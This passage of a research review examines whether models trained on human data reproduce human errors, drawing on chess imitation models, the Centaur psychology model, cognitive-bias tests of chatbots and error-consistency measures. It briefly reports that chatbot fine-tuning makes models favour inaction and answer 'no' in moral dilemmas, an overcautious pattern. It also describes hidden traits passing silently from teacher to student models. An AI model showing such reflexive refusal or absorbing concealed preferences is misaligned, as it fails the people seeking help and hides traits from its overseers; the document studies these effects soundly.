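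R1's match with human response times probably comes from the tasks, because harder problems require more steps from almost anyone. Even so, the result shows that imitators can miss a pattern that is present in their training data. The students learned R1's general style but not the pattern in its output lengths that made it human-like, which a better imitator would have reproduced.

### When the teacher is a person

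All these teachers were models, and several were copies of their students, whereas a person shares neither starting weights nor an output layer with a language model.

This makes it less likely that a model will acquire people's hidden traits. In subliminal learning, the same weights affect both the teacher's numbers and its preference for owls, so a student that copies the numbers also acquires some of the preference. A person who loves owls might also choose slightly unusual numbers, but whatever connects the two is in that person's brain. A network could learn to predict those numbers without changing its attitude to owls, or its attitude could change in the wrong direction, as happened with the student in the two-weight example.

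Human ratings may have the same limit. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student saw none of the teacher's writing and learned only from the scores a judge model gave its answers. The student still picked up the judge's hidden preference, but the researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model from the student's. A human rater is presumably even less like the student. The limit does not apply to a rater's open preferences, such as a liking for long or flattering answers, because the scores reward those directly.

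*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, however, describes a 2026 study in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, passed traits between models with different architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between models when the teacher's answers covered a broad range of subjects. Perhaps the teacher's choice of words conveyed the trait despite the filtering, in a form that any model trained on human text could use. If so, some human traits could reach a model in the same way without shared weights, since human writing is also ordinary language on a wide range of subjects.

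A model can copy visible errors without this kind of hidden connection, because predicting them lowers its loss however much it differs from the people who made them. Student models filtered out some of their supervisors' visible errors, mainly those that were random or hard to learn, but they copied more errors with more training. Anchoring counts as a visible error only where the records include the number each person had just seen.

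## Models trained on records of human choices

Online chess leaves unusually complete records of human decisions. The website Lichess stores every move, along with the players' ratings and the time left on their clocks, and a chess engine can evaluate each move. Researchers can therefore check whether a model trained on these games reproduces people's mistakes as well as their good moves.

### Predicting human chess moves

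McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine neural networks, called Maia, on chess games between people. Each network learned from 12 million games by players in a different narrow rating band. The bands ranged from 1100 to 1900, and the average rating on Lichess was about 1500. The training was ordinary behavioural cloning, with the position as the situation and the human move as the action. Leela, an engine of similar design that learns by playing itself, can go from random moves to superhuman play in the same number of games.

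At their best, the Maia networks matched the human move about 51% to 53% of the time. The best version of Leela reached 46%, and the best version of Stockfish, a conventional engine, reached 41%. Each Maia network was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from, whereas no version of either engine was especially accurate for one level of player.

The strongest versions of Stockfish predicted players' moves better than the weakened versions did at almost every level, including for weak players. Programmers usually weaken an engine by limiting how many moves ahead it searches. A weakened Stockfish would have predicted weak players well if they had differed from strong players only in having a shorter horizon, like the shopkeeper who plans one week ahead. Adding a search to Maia made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. The networks had learned human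 limits that nobody had specified and that a shorter search does not reproduce.

Later models are more accurate. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one model, trained on 169 million games, that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on the same 884,049 positions.

| Model | Human moves matched |
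|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5 is a general language model, yet it beat both older Maias. One likely reason is that it had the game's earlier moves and they did not. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 also predicts much better with the last seven positions than with the current one alone. No model could reach 100% accuracy, because players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position.

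Models can also learn the habits of individual players if they have enough games. *Matilda* (2026) reports that tuning Maia to one person raises its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points when it has at least 5,000 of that person's games, but that about 1,000 games are too few to help. A newer method starts from the profiles of other players and needs only about 20 games. The description-length condition predicts this reduction, because a personal habit takes far fewer bits to describe as a small variation on a known type of player than from scratch, so it becomes worth learning after far fewer games.

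### Blunders and the clock

In most of these studies, a blunder is a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia predicted blunders more accurately than Leela, although both predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones.

They also trained separate networks to predict whether a player was about to blunder. On a test set in which half the moves were blunders, the best network was right 71.7% of the time, using the position, the ratings, the clock and an engine's evaluation. Another network predicted whether more than 10% of players had blundered in a position that many had reached, and it was right 76.9% of the time. Some positions therefore reliably lead people to blunder, so many blunders are not random slips.

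Even so, a model that always picks the most probable move will seldom blunder. Suppose 30% of players blunder in a certain position, but with six different moves, each chosen by 5% of players. The most probable move is then almost certainly sound. Tarun Kumar S (2026) describes this in *Otter* as a limitation of all earlier human chess models, but does not measure it. Sampling moves according to their probabilities should reproduce the human blunder rate if the model's probabilities are accurate.

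In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) found that a model imitates human moves accurately under time pressure only if it has the clock as an input. They trained two nearly identical models, gave the clock to just one, and sampled moves from both in positions where the human player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

| Who chose the move | Blunders |
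|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
| Model with the clock | 11.4% |
| Same model, with the clock set to show plenty of time | 9.0% |
| Model without the clock | 9.5% |

Without the clock as an input, the model learned an average of relaxed and hurried play, so its moves were too weak when people had plenty of time and too strong when they were rushed. A model trained on anchored estimates has the same problem when the records leave out the wheel number.

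Even without the clock, the model made four-fifths as many blunders as people did, so the position alone still accounted for most human blunders. The model did not reproduce the errors that came from the player's circumstances.

### Predicting a blunder without sharing the ignorance

A beginner at chess may lose a queen because they didn't notice the threat to it. A model could predict this blunder because it also fails to represent the threat, or it could represent the threat and still predict the blunder.

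Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested whether Maia-2 still represents threats and other chess concepts when it imitates weak players. They chose more than a million positions in which the model blunders when its rating input is low and finds the best move when the input is high. For each of 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect the concept from the model's internal activity. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating, so the model represented threats about as well when it was imitating a beginner.

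The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a choice of move. In positions not used for this retraining, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Training the layer only on activity from the highest rating setting raised it almost as much, to 80.0%.

This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a model can learn to predict human errors without being prone to them. It does not mean that a model imitating a weak player contains a strong general player, because Jiao and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each concept, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts. The probes also covered only features visible on the current board, so Maia-2 may still lack the ability to plan several moves ahead, which people need for many good decisions.

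### Averaging errors away

A model trained on weak players can play better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave this effect its name and explained it as a kind of vote. A model that has learned from many players gives each move a probability equal to the share of players who would choose it, so its most probable move is the one that more players would choose than any other.

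If 40% of players find the right move in a position and four wrong moves attract 15% each, most players are wrong, but a model that picks the most popular move is always right. If instead 45% find the right move and the other 55% all choose the same wrong one, the model is always wrong, even though the players are more accurate.

A continuous setting called temperature covers the range between sampling and always taking the top choice. At temperature τ, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to one. The table shows how often the model would play the right move in each case.

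| Temperature | Scattered errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, the model only reproduces the mixture of players. Zhang and colleagues proved that if all the players contribute equally in every position, the model cannot beat the best of them at this temperature, because its average result is the average of theirs.

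To test the theory, researchers trained three models on Lichess games, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned only from the text of the games, without ratings or a list of legal moves. At a temperature close to zero, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about a 1500 level. The gain came mostly from large improvements in a few positions, as expected if the vote removes occasional serious blunders.

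The third model did not rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in this way. They found that stronger groups of players varied less in their choice of move, but this is weaker support than it may seem, because players can agree on a good move as easily as on a bad one. The researchers could also measure this variety only in common positions, mainly in openings and endgames.

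Random errors therefore tend to disappear, while shared errors become more frequent. Random errors disappeared, for example, when student models learned from supervisors with randomly flipped labels. Anchoring is a shared error, and in the simplified wheel experiment, a model that learned how often people give each estimate and always chose the more common one would give a high estimate every time the wheel landed on 65 and never when it landed on 10. It would show much stronger anchoring than the people it learned from.

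Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the vote "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can outperform the people in its data. They tested all three by training language models on text from simulated experts, who often made mistakes when describing an invented world. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts but made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

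"Skill selection" can remove even a shared misconception if the people who know better write more about the subject. Suppose that 90% of people hold the same false belief about a point of law and the other 10% are lawyers who know the truth. If each lawyer writes about it 20 times as often as each non-lawyer, about 69% of the text will be correct, and so will the model's top answer. Skill selection would not remove a quirk that lawyers share with everyone else.

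"Skill generalisation", in which the model combines facts that no single expert knows all of, was harder. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Combining knowledge this way could let a model correct an error that everyone in its data makes, but the experiment did not test that.

Models can also do worse than the people they imitate. Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues (2022), in *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance*, had five people collect coins in a virtual field and trained a separate model on each of 50 eight-minute runs. None of the models matched the human results. Each learned from only one run, so it could not average over many people's choices. The models also had no memory, while people could remember which areas they had cleared.

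### Misleading cues

An imitation learner can also learn to rely on something that accompanies an action instead of what causes it. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this problem causal confusion in 2019. Their example was a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on video of the road and the dashboard can predict braking from the light alone and ignore the pedestrians. It predicts the recorded driver's braking very well, but on the road it may never brake, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

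De Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in simulated control tasks and video games by including the previous action in the model's input. The extra information helped the models predict the demonstrator's actions but made them worse at the task. The same year, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues reported a similar fault in simulated driving. In recordings, a car standing still at one moment is nearly always still at the next, so their models sometimes stopped and failed to start again.

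A simplicity prior makes this problem worse because "brake when the light is on" has a much shorter description than a rule for recognising pedestrians. More recordings of the same kind will not provide evidence against the shorter rule. The model also isn't copying a human error, since no driver brakes because of the light. De Haan and colleagues proposed letting the learner find out which cues matter, either by trying different ones while acting or by asking the expert.

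Relying on earlier actions becomes dangerous when a model moves from predicting to acting. In the chess tests, people made the earlier moves, so relying on them improved the predictions. When a model plays or drives by itself, the history contains its own actions, and a tendency to repeat the last one can sustain itself.

Changing one cue while keeping everything else the same can reveal causal confusion that a good prediction score would miss. Dziwniel and Lu did this with the clock. They set it to show plenty of time and, when testing a larger version of their model, also swapped clock readings between positions. In severe time trouble, the larger model had been 4.9 percentage points more accurate than Maia-3, and the swap removed 4.3 of those points. The model was therefore using the clock itself, not just features of the positions that tend to arise when time is short.

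### Centaur and its critics

The largest attempt to train a model on human choices across many tasks, rather than a single task such as chess, is *Centaur* (2024), which *Nature* published in July 2025. Its training data, called Psych-101, contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on these records with a memory-saving form of LoRA.

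Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists usually design for one kind of task. The researchers also report that it generalised to tasks with a changed structure, to entirely new domains, and to new cover stories, which change a task's setting but keep the task itself. For example, a choice between slot machines might become a choice between fishing spots.

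*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that this is unsurprising, because the records contain regular links between what people saw and what they chose, and next-token prediction is good at learning such links. That is a fair objection to Centaur as an explanation of the mind, but it is consistent with the claim that models can learn human quirks from records, and if anything depends on it. The paper also recommends measuring how much people vary on each task, which would give a rough idea of the lowest loss any model could reach, and so of how many human regularities Centaur still misses.

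A more serious doubt is whether Centaur follows the task at all. Someone who knows that people tend to repeat a choice that has just been rewarded could predict the results of many experiments fairly well without reading the instructions. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) systematically altered the model's input to test whether it understood the task or relied on superficial statistical cues. They conclude that Centaur is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions. If so, some of its success on new versions of old tasks may come from response patterns that stay the same when the task's cover story changes.

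*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its fine-tuning data. Participants sort cards and are told only "right" or "wrong", from which they have to work out the sorting rule. The rule changes without warning. People generally do well, but they sometimes stick to the old rule or lose track of the new one. Centaur made both errors much more often than people, and a model designed for the task predicted human choices better than Centaur did.

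People also make these kinds of error, but not at this rate. Causal confusion is one possible explanation. When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, its input includes that person's real earlier choices, and people often continue with the same rule. When Centaur takes the test itself, its input contains its own earlier choices, so a learned tendency to continue could keep it on the wrong rule for too long. The test does not establish that this happened.

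In other tasks, Centaur lacks human limits. According to Science (2025), critics pointed out that it can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. The digits are in its input, so nothing forces it to forget them. Fine-tuning on human choices evidently did not give it a general human memory limit.

Centaur's reported success in new domains may be consistent with its failure at card sorting, because a new task can involve a quirk that also appears in the training tasks or one that is rare in the training data. The researchers tested Centaur on people, stories and tasks left out of training, but they did not leave out every example of a particular quirk. If Centaur shows a human quirk in a new experiment, it may have learned that quirk from one of the 160 experiments in its training data, or from descriptions in Llama's pretraining text. A stricter test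 would remove every example of one quirk from the training records, across all tasks, and check whether the model still shows it.

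## Tests of language models for human decision biases

Most researchers who test language models for human biases do not control the models' training data. They take a finished chatbot, ask it the kind of question psychologists ask people, and check whether an irrelevant detail changes the answer.

### Two versions of one question

The usual design has a control version of a question and a treatment version that adds a detail. In an anchoring test described by Itzhak and colleagues, the control version asks what share of something a manager would allocate to a certain purpose. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. Nothing in the scenario supports 74% over any other figure, so a model that ignores the anchor should give the same average answer to both versions.

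A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so researchers ask each version several times and compare the averages. One common score is

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

where μ_C and μ_T are the average option numbers chosen in the control and treatment versions, and n is the number of options. The factor k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction psychologists expect from people.

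Suppose there are 11 options, from 0% to 100%, and the anchor of 74% raises the average choice from option 6 to option 8. The score is 2/10, or 0.2. If the average fell to option 4 instead, the score would be −0.2. The model would be just as sensitive to the anchor, but it would not be making the human error. An average score near zero can mean that the model ignores the irrelevant detail, or that the detail raises its answers in some scenarios and lowers them in others. Reporting the size of each shift as well as its direction helps distinguish these cases.

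### Six biases in seven models

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used this score on 30 vignettes (short decision scenarios), five for each of six biases, from a benchmark by Simon Malberg and colleagues. Seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families answered each version ten times at each reasoning setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Mean score | 95% interval |
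|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Stay close to a number they have just seen | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or losses | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Escalation of commitment | Persist with a failing plan they have already backed | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
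| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |
| Availability | Judge events likelier when examples come easily to mind | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |

Anchoring was the only bias that shifted answers in the same direction as in humans, and it did so in all seven models. The average shift would be about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale. Framing, escalation of commitment, confirmation bias and loss aversion shifted answers in the opposite direction in all seven models. Availability had little effect.

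Of the four reversals, only the one for framing was statistically reliable. The study's main weakness is that it tests each bias with only five vignettes, and neither more models nor more calls can make up for that. If a bias had no real effect, all five vignettes would still shift the same way by chance one time in 16, which is more often than the usual limit of one in 20 for statistical significance. Kraishan therefore used a test that also takes the size of the shifts into account and corrected it for the number of biases. Only anchoring and framing passed.

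The agreement among the seven models is also weaker evidence than it seems. They all answered the same five vignettes, so one oddly worded vignette could have pushed them all in the same direction. Kraishan compared their answers with the direction psychologists predict, not with the answers of people who read the same vignettes.

The score for loss aversion is hard to interpret for another reason. Kraishan treats any nonzero score as sensitivity to something irrelevant, but also notes that a decision-maker who maximised expected payoff would score negatively on these choices. The models may therefore have lacked loss aversion rather than shown its opposite.

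Kraishan mainly asked whether longer reasoning reduces bias, as it should if models make these errors by answering too hastily. Reasoning models did no better than comparable models answering without extended reasoning. Their average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.031 larger, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No model's shifts reliably shrank as it reasoned for longer.

However, the range of reasoning lengths was narrow. Claude Haiku 4.5 used no reasoning tokens at the lowest setting and about 620 on average at the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three settings that allowed reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded their reasoning limits. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a model would behave if it worked on a decision for hours.

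Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring vignettes. The average reduction was only 0.015 and fell just short of statistical significance.

### Anchoring and what a model already knows

The judgements in the anchoring vignettes, such as how much to allocate, have no correct answer. Anchoring can be much weaker on factual questions. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on questions with known numerical answers. Each prompt included a number that was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5 and was described as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, a close equivalent of the wheel of fortune.

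The usual measure in such tests is the anchoring index, the gap between the estimates after a high and a low anchor divided by the gap between the anchors. For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, this is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. Jhang calculated it from the logarithms of the estimates and anchors. The average index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The much smaller Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95.

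The low figure for GPT-6.1 Sol is hard to interpret because, in a pilot, the model could already answer too many of the questions correctly and so had no reason to rely on a random number for them.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested anchoring in gpt-oss-120b with questions about real and invented quantities. The model's median anchoring index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and about 0.95 on invented quantities, such as figures for commodities that do not exist. Bose puts the human figure at about 0.49 and notes that people anchor substantially even when they know something about the answer. Bose did not test questions on which the model had partial knowledge, where its index might have fallen between 0 and 0.95.

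Whether a model resists an anchor may depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and followed them when they were unsure, whether or not their answers were correct. This is roughly what one would expect from a learner that weighs a new number against its prior beliefs.

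### When following an anchor is reasonable

Some anchoring may not be an error. The philosopher David Thorstad argues this in *Cognitive bias in large language models*, drawing on philosophers and psychologists who defend people against similar charges. On Thorstad's definition, a model has a cognitive bias if the same behaviour in a person would violate a genuine standard of good reasoning. Merely using an anchor doesn't meet that definition. For example, house buyers offer more when the asking price is higher, which can be reasonable because the asking price is evidence of what the house is worth.

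One of Thorstad's cases is a model that learned to classify descriptions of drug pairs using five labels. In the training data, 85.2% of the examples were labeled "no interaction". The researchers, Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng, then replaced all the medical terms with "N/A". They reasoned that an unbiased model would choose each label 20% of the time, so they counted any departure from this as bias. After training on the full dataset, the model chose "no interaction" about 72% of the time. Thorstad replies that a model with nothing else to go on should rely on how common each label is, and that this one relied on it too little, if anything.

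The main example of anchoring comes from Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt, who placed a tempting but wrong solution before a programming task and found that models copied parts of it. Thorstad points out that the wrong solutions often began with lines from the correct one, and that the models had trained mostly on prompts from people who wanted a good answer, so it was reasonable for them to treat the code as relevant. To prove bias, Jones and Steinhardt would have had to show that the models gave the code more weight than it deserved.

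A randomly generated number is a harder test of this defence, because it carries no information about the answer. In Jhang's experiment, Qwen3-8B's answers followed such numbers almost completely. The prompts described the number as random, which weakens the argument that a model can reasonably use it because people rarely put pointless numbers in a prompt. Unless the model misinterpreted that description, its behaviour is anchoring bias even by Thorstad's standard.

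The defence is much stronger for Bose's invented quantities, where the anchor was the only information about the size of the answer. Bose offers the same interpretation. The allocation question is in between. A manager who hears "more than 74%" might reasonably take it as a hint about the usual figure, but the question gives no reason to think that its writer knows it.

Thorstad also suggests that when two very different kinds of mind show the same apparent bias, the bias is more likely to be a sensible response to the problem than a mistake that both happen to make. This would be a strong argument if the two had learned separately. But language models learned from human writing, so they could match people by copying human mistakes.

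### Preferences and beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on six questions about preferences, such as choosing between gambles, and ten about beliefs, such as estimating a probability. They collected 100 answers to each question from each model and classed each answer as rational, human-like (matching the most common human error) or neither.

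In one pair of preference questions from Kahneman and Tversky, people first imagine they have received $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. Most take the sure $500. They then imagine they have received $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. This time, most choose the gamble. Yet both questions offer the same final outcomes, which are $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

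The table shows how many questions each family's largest recent model answered mostly in the human way or mostly rationally.

| Model | Preference questions, mostly human-like | Belief questions, mostly rational |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

Older models showed less of this pattern. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two belief questions. Similarly, larger models gave more rational answers about beliefs, and fewer about preferences, than smaller models of the same generation. The larger models also gave more human-like answers about preferences, but that increase was not statistically significant.

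A forecasting task mostly supported the finding about beliefs. The models saw a chart of a fluctuating quantity and had to predict its next values. People usually expect a high or low value to persist for longer than it does, and so did the smaller models. The larger models estimated persistence almost correctly when forecasting one step ahead, but made the same error as people when forecasting five steps ahead.

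Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings made the larger models' preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power made their beliefs more accurate. They did not test either explanation. The first is hard to square with Kraishan's results, because the later models in that study had also gone through heavy post-training but leaned away from human choices on framing and loss aversion. But Kraishan used newly written workplace scenarios instead of the psychologists' original questions, so the difference in results may come from the questions rather than the models.

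### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Early studies also disagreed about how post-training affects bias. According to Kraishan, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported in 2023 that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models had weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. *Instructed to Bias*, published the same year, found that models often became more biased after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers. For example, instruction tuning raised the score of Google's T5 model from 0.09 to 0.17 on a measure of the certainty effect, the extra appeal of a guaranteed prize.

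OLMo moved in the opposite direction to T5, from 0.00 to −0.13. Itzhak and colleagues chose these two models for their instruction-data swap because of this contrast. If the data caused the difference, OLMo should have become more like T5 after training on T5's data, and T5 more like OLMo after training on OLMo's. Instead, most versions of each model kept their original direction on the certainty effect and on a measure of how prior beliefs affect logical judgements.

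Pretraining had a modest effect across all 32 biases. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same pretraining and 1.33 between models with different pretraining, a difference of about 12%. The corresponding difference for instruction data was about 4%. When they compared the models scenario by scenario, instruction data also had a statistically significant effect, but a smaller one than pretraining.

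Chance also affected the scores. The researchers fine-tuned each model again on its original data with three random seeds and averaged the results. These averages correlated with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned version at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The correlations may be lower partly because the new training was simplified, using LoRA and, for T5, a small sample of the original data.

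The pretrained models scored close to zero on the certainty effect, which may seem inconsistent with tracing biases to pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out, but they inferred this bias rather than measuring it. Alternatively, models without instruction tuning may often fail to follow the task, making their answers too erratic to show a bias they already have.

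Fine-tuning can also create a new bias. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often favoured doing nothing over acting. Most also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not, so their advice could change with the wording of the question.

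404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also answer "no" when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help.

Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. This is compatible with the result of the swap, which compared broad profiles over many biases and did not involve human ratings. A test that looks only for human errors could easily miss the preference for "no", which cannot be a copy of a human habit if people answering the same dilemmas do not have it.

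### Remembered experiments

A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of many of the experiments that researchers use to test it, along with the results. The model might therefore give the human answer because it has memorized what people did. This is a serious concern for the study by Bini and colleagues, who used the psychologists' original questions. Memorization could even explain their main finding. Textbooks usually give the correct answer to a question about probability, but for a choice between gambles they mostly describe what people choose. A model that had memorized more textbook material would look more rational about beliefs and more human in its preferences.

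Rewording a test is a simple way to check whether a model still answers as people do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) did this with moral scenarios and found that models no longer matched human answers consistently.

Bose tested both textbook and invented versions of each experiment, with and without naming the experiment in the prompt. In Solomon Asch's study of conformity, people had to say which line matched another in length after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer, and about a third went along with the group. gpt-oss-120b never gave the group's answer when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt called the task a replication of Asch's experiment, the model gave the group's answer 83% of the time, and in those responses it stated the correct answer before overriding it. This behavior is much like that of Yudkowsky's actor playing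 an error-prone person.

Llama 3.3 70B conformed only when Bose also told it to be agreeable. It then followed the group in 46% of trials with the textbook lines, but in only 4% of trials with invented strings of symbols. A model that had memorized the line experiment would show such a drop.

Framing gave a different result. In the standard problem, people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble during a disease outbreak. They tend to prefer the sure outcome when the options describe lives saved, and the gamble when they describe lives lost. Bose compared how often gpt-oss-120b chose the sure option in each frame. The difference was 2 percentage points when the experiment was not named, 62 when it was, and 79 when it was named but used an invented story about something else. The difference in people is about 50 points.

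Recall of the textbook numbers cannot explain a larger effect on the invented story. The model may instead have learned in general terms what framing experiments are supposed to show and acted accordingly. But Bose tested framing on only one model, with just one textbook story and one invented story.

Anchoring is the bias least likely to come from the model remembering a published experiment, because it appeared on invented quantities whether or not the prompt named it. It could still be a copied error, a shared-bias error, or a reasonable use of a hint, all of which can produce the same signed score. Human writing contains many answers that stay close to a number in the question, sometimes because the writer was anchored and sometimes because the number was informative. A model could learn to stay close to such numbers from the informative cases alone, then do the same with a random number.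 Researchers would have to control the training text to tell these explanations apart, and none of these tests did.

The absence of a bias in a model is also hard to interpret. Bose found almost no sign in gpt-oss-120b of the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a project because of what one has already spent on it, even when the prompt named the experiment. In people, mentioning past spending raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. The model's training data surely included descriptions of this error, so training on descriptions of a bias was not enough to make the model show it when prompted. However, the scenarios stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective, which made the right answer unusually obvious. The model had also gone through post-training, and Bose did not test whether it showed the effect before that.

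## Comparing human and model errors item by item

A bias score averages over many questions, so it gives little information about which ones were answered wrongly. Comparing a person's and a model's answers question by question is a stricter test, because two systems that solve problems in the same way should tend to fail on the same ones. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) treats matching errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since different strategies can fail on the same questions.

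The "rotating snakes" illusion, for example, is a still picture that seems to move. Watanabe and colleagues reported in 2018 that a neural network reproduced the effect. People see the motion only when they blink or make small eye movements. The network did neither, so *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) argues that the network must have made the same error in a different way.

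### The error-consistency score

Two observers who are usually right will agree on most items even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos and colleagues correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both observers are right or both are wrong. If one is right with probability p and the other with probability q, then

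chance agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, their expected chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which includes about four questions that both get wrong. If they actually agree on 84 questions, they share 12 errors, and their score is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A score of 1 means that they miss exactly the same questions, and a score of 0 means that they agree only as often as chance predicts.

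Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, the score is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other if the rest were independent. Copying half of the results would give an agreement of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84, as in the example. The copying is hypothetical, so a high score does not show that a model learned its errors from people.

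Unequal accuracy limits how high the score can go. Suppose the person still gets 80 questions right but the model gets 95. Even if the person also missed all five of the questions the model missed, they would agree on only 85 questions. Chance agreement would be 0.77, so the score could be at most 0.35. A perfect model scores 0 with anyone who makes a mistake. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend tests on which people get about half the items right, because the score then measures copying regardless of the model's accuracy.

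The score is also noisy. Even with 400 items, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed published results for vision models, the gap between people and models remained, but many of the differences between models were not statistically significant. The score also measures only part of an error pattern, since it doesn't depend on which wrong answer each observer gave.

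### Image classifiers

An image classifier is an imitation learner with a very narrow task, which is to reproduce the labels that people gave to photographs. The labels do not determine which features it should use. Funke and colleagues note that a network can do well on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by relying on either shape or texture.

Around 2019, researchers separated shape from texture by making images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the texture of a clock. People nearly always named the shape, while the networks of the time tended to name the texture. Classifying by either shape or texture had worked on ordinary photographs, and the networks' inductive bias favoured texture, the rule that people do not use.

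Geirhos and colleagues then compared errors on individual images. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, and 16 networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images. On the images with conflicting cues, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331. Error consistency between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, was 0.068. It was 0.066 for CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, and 0.080 for AlexNet, which dates from 2012.

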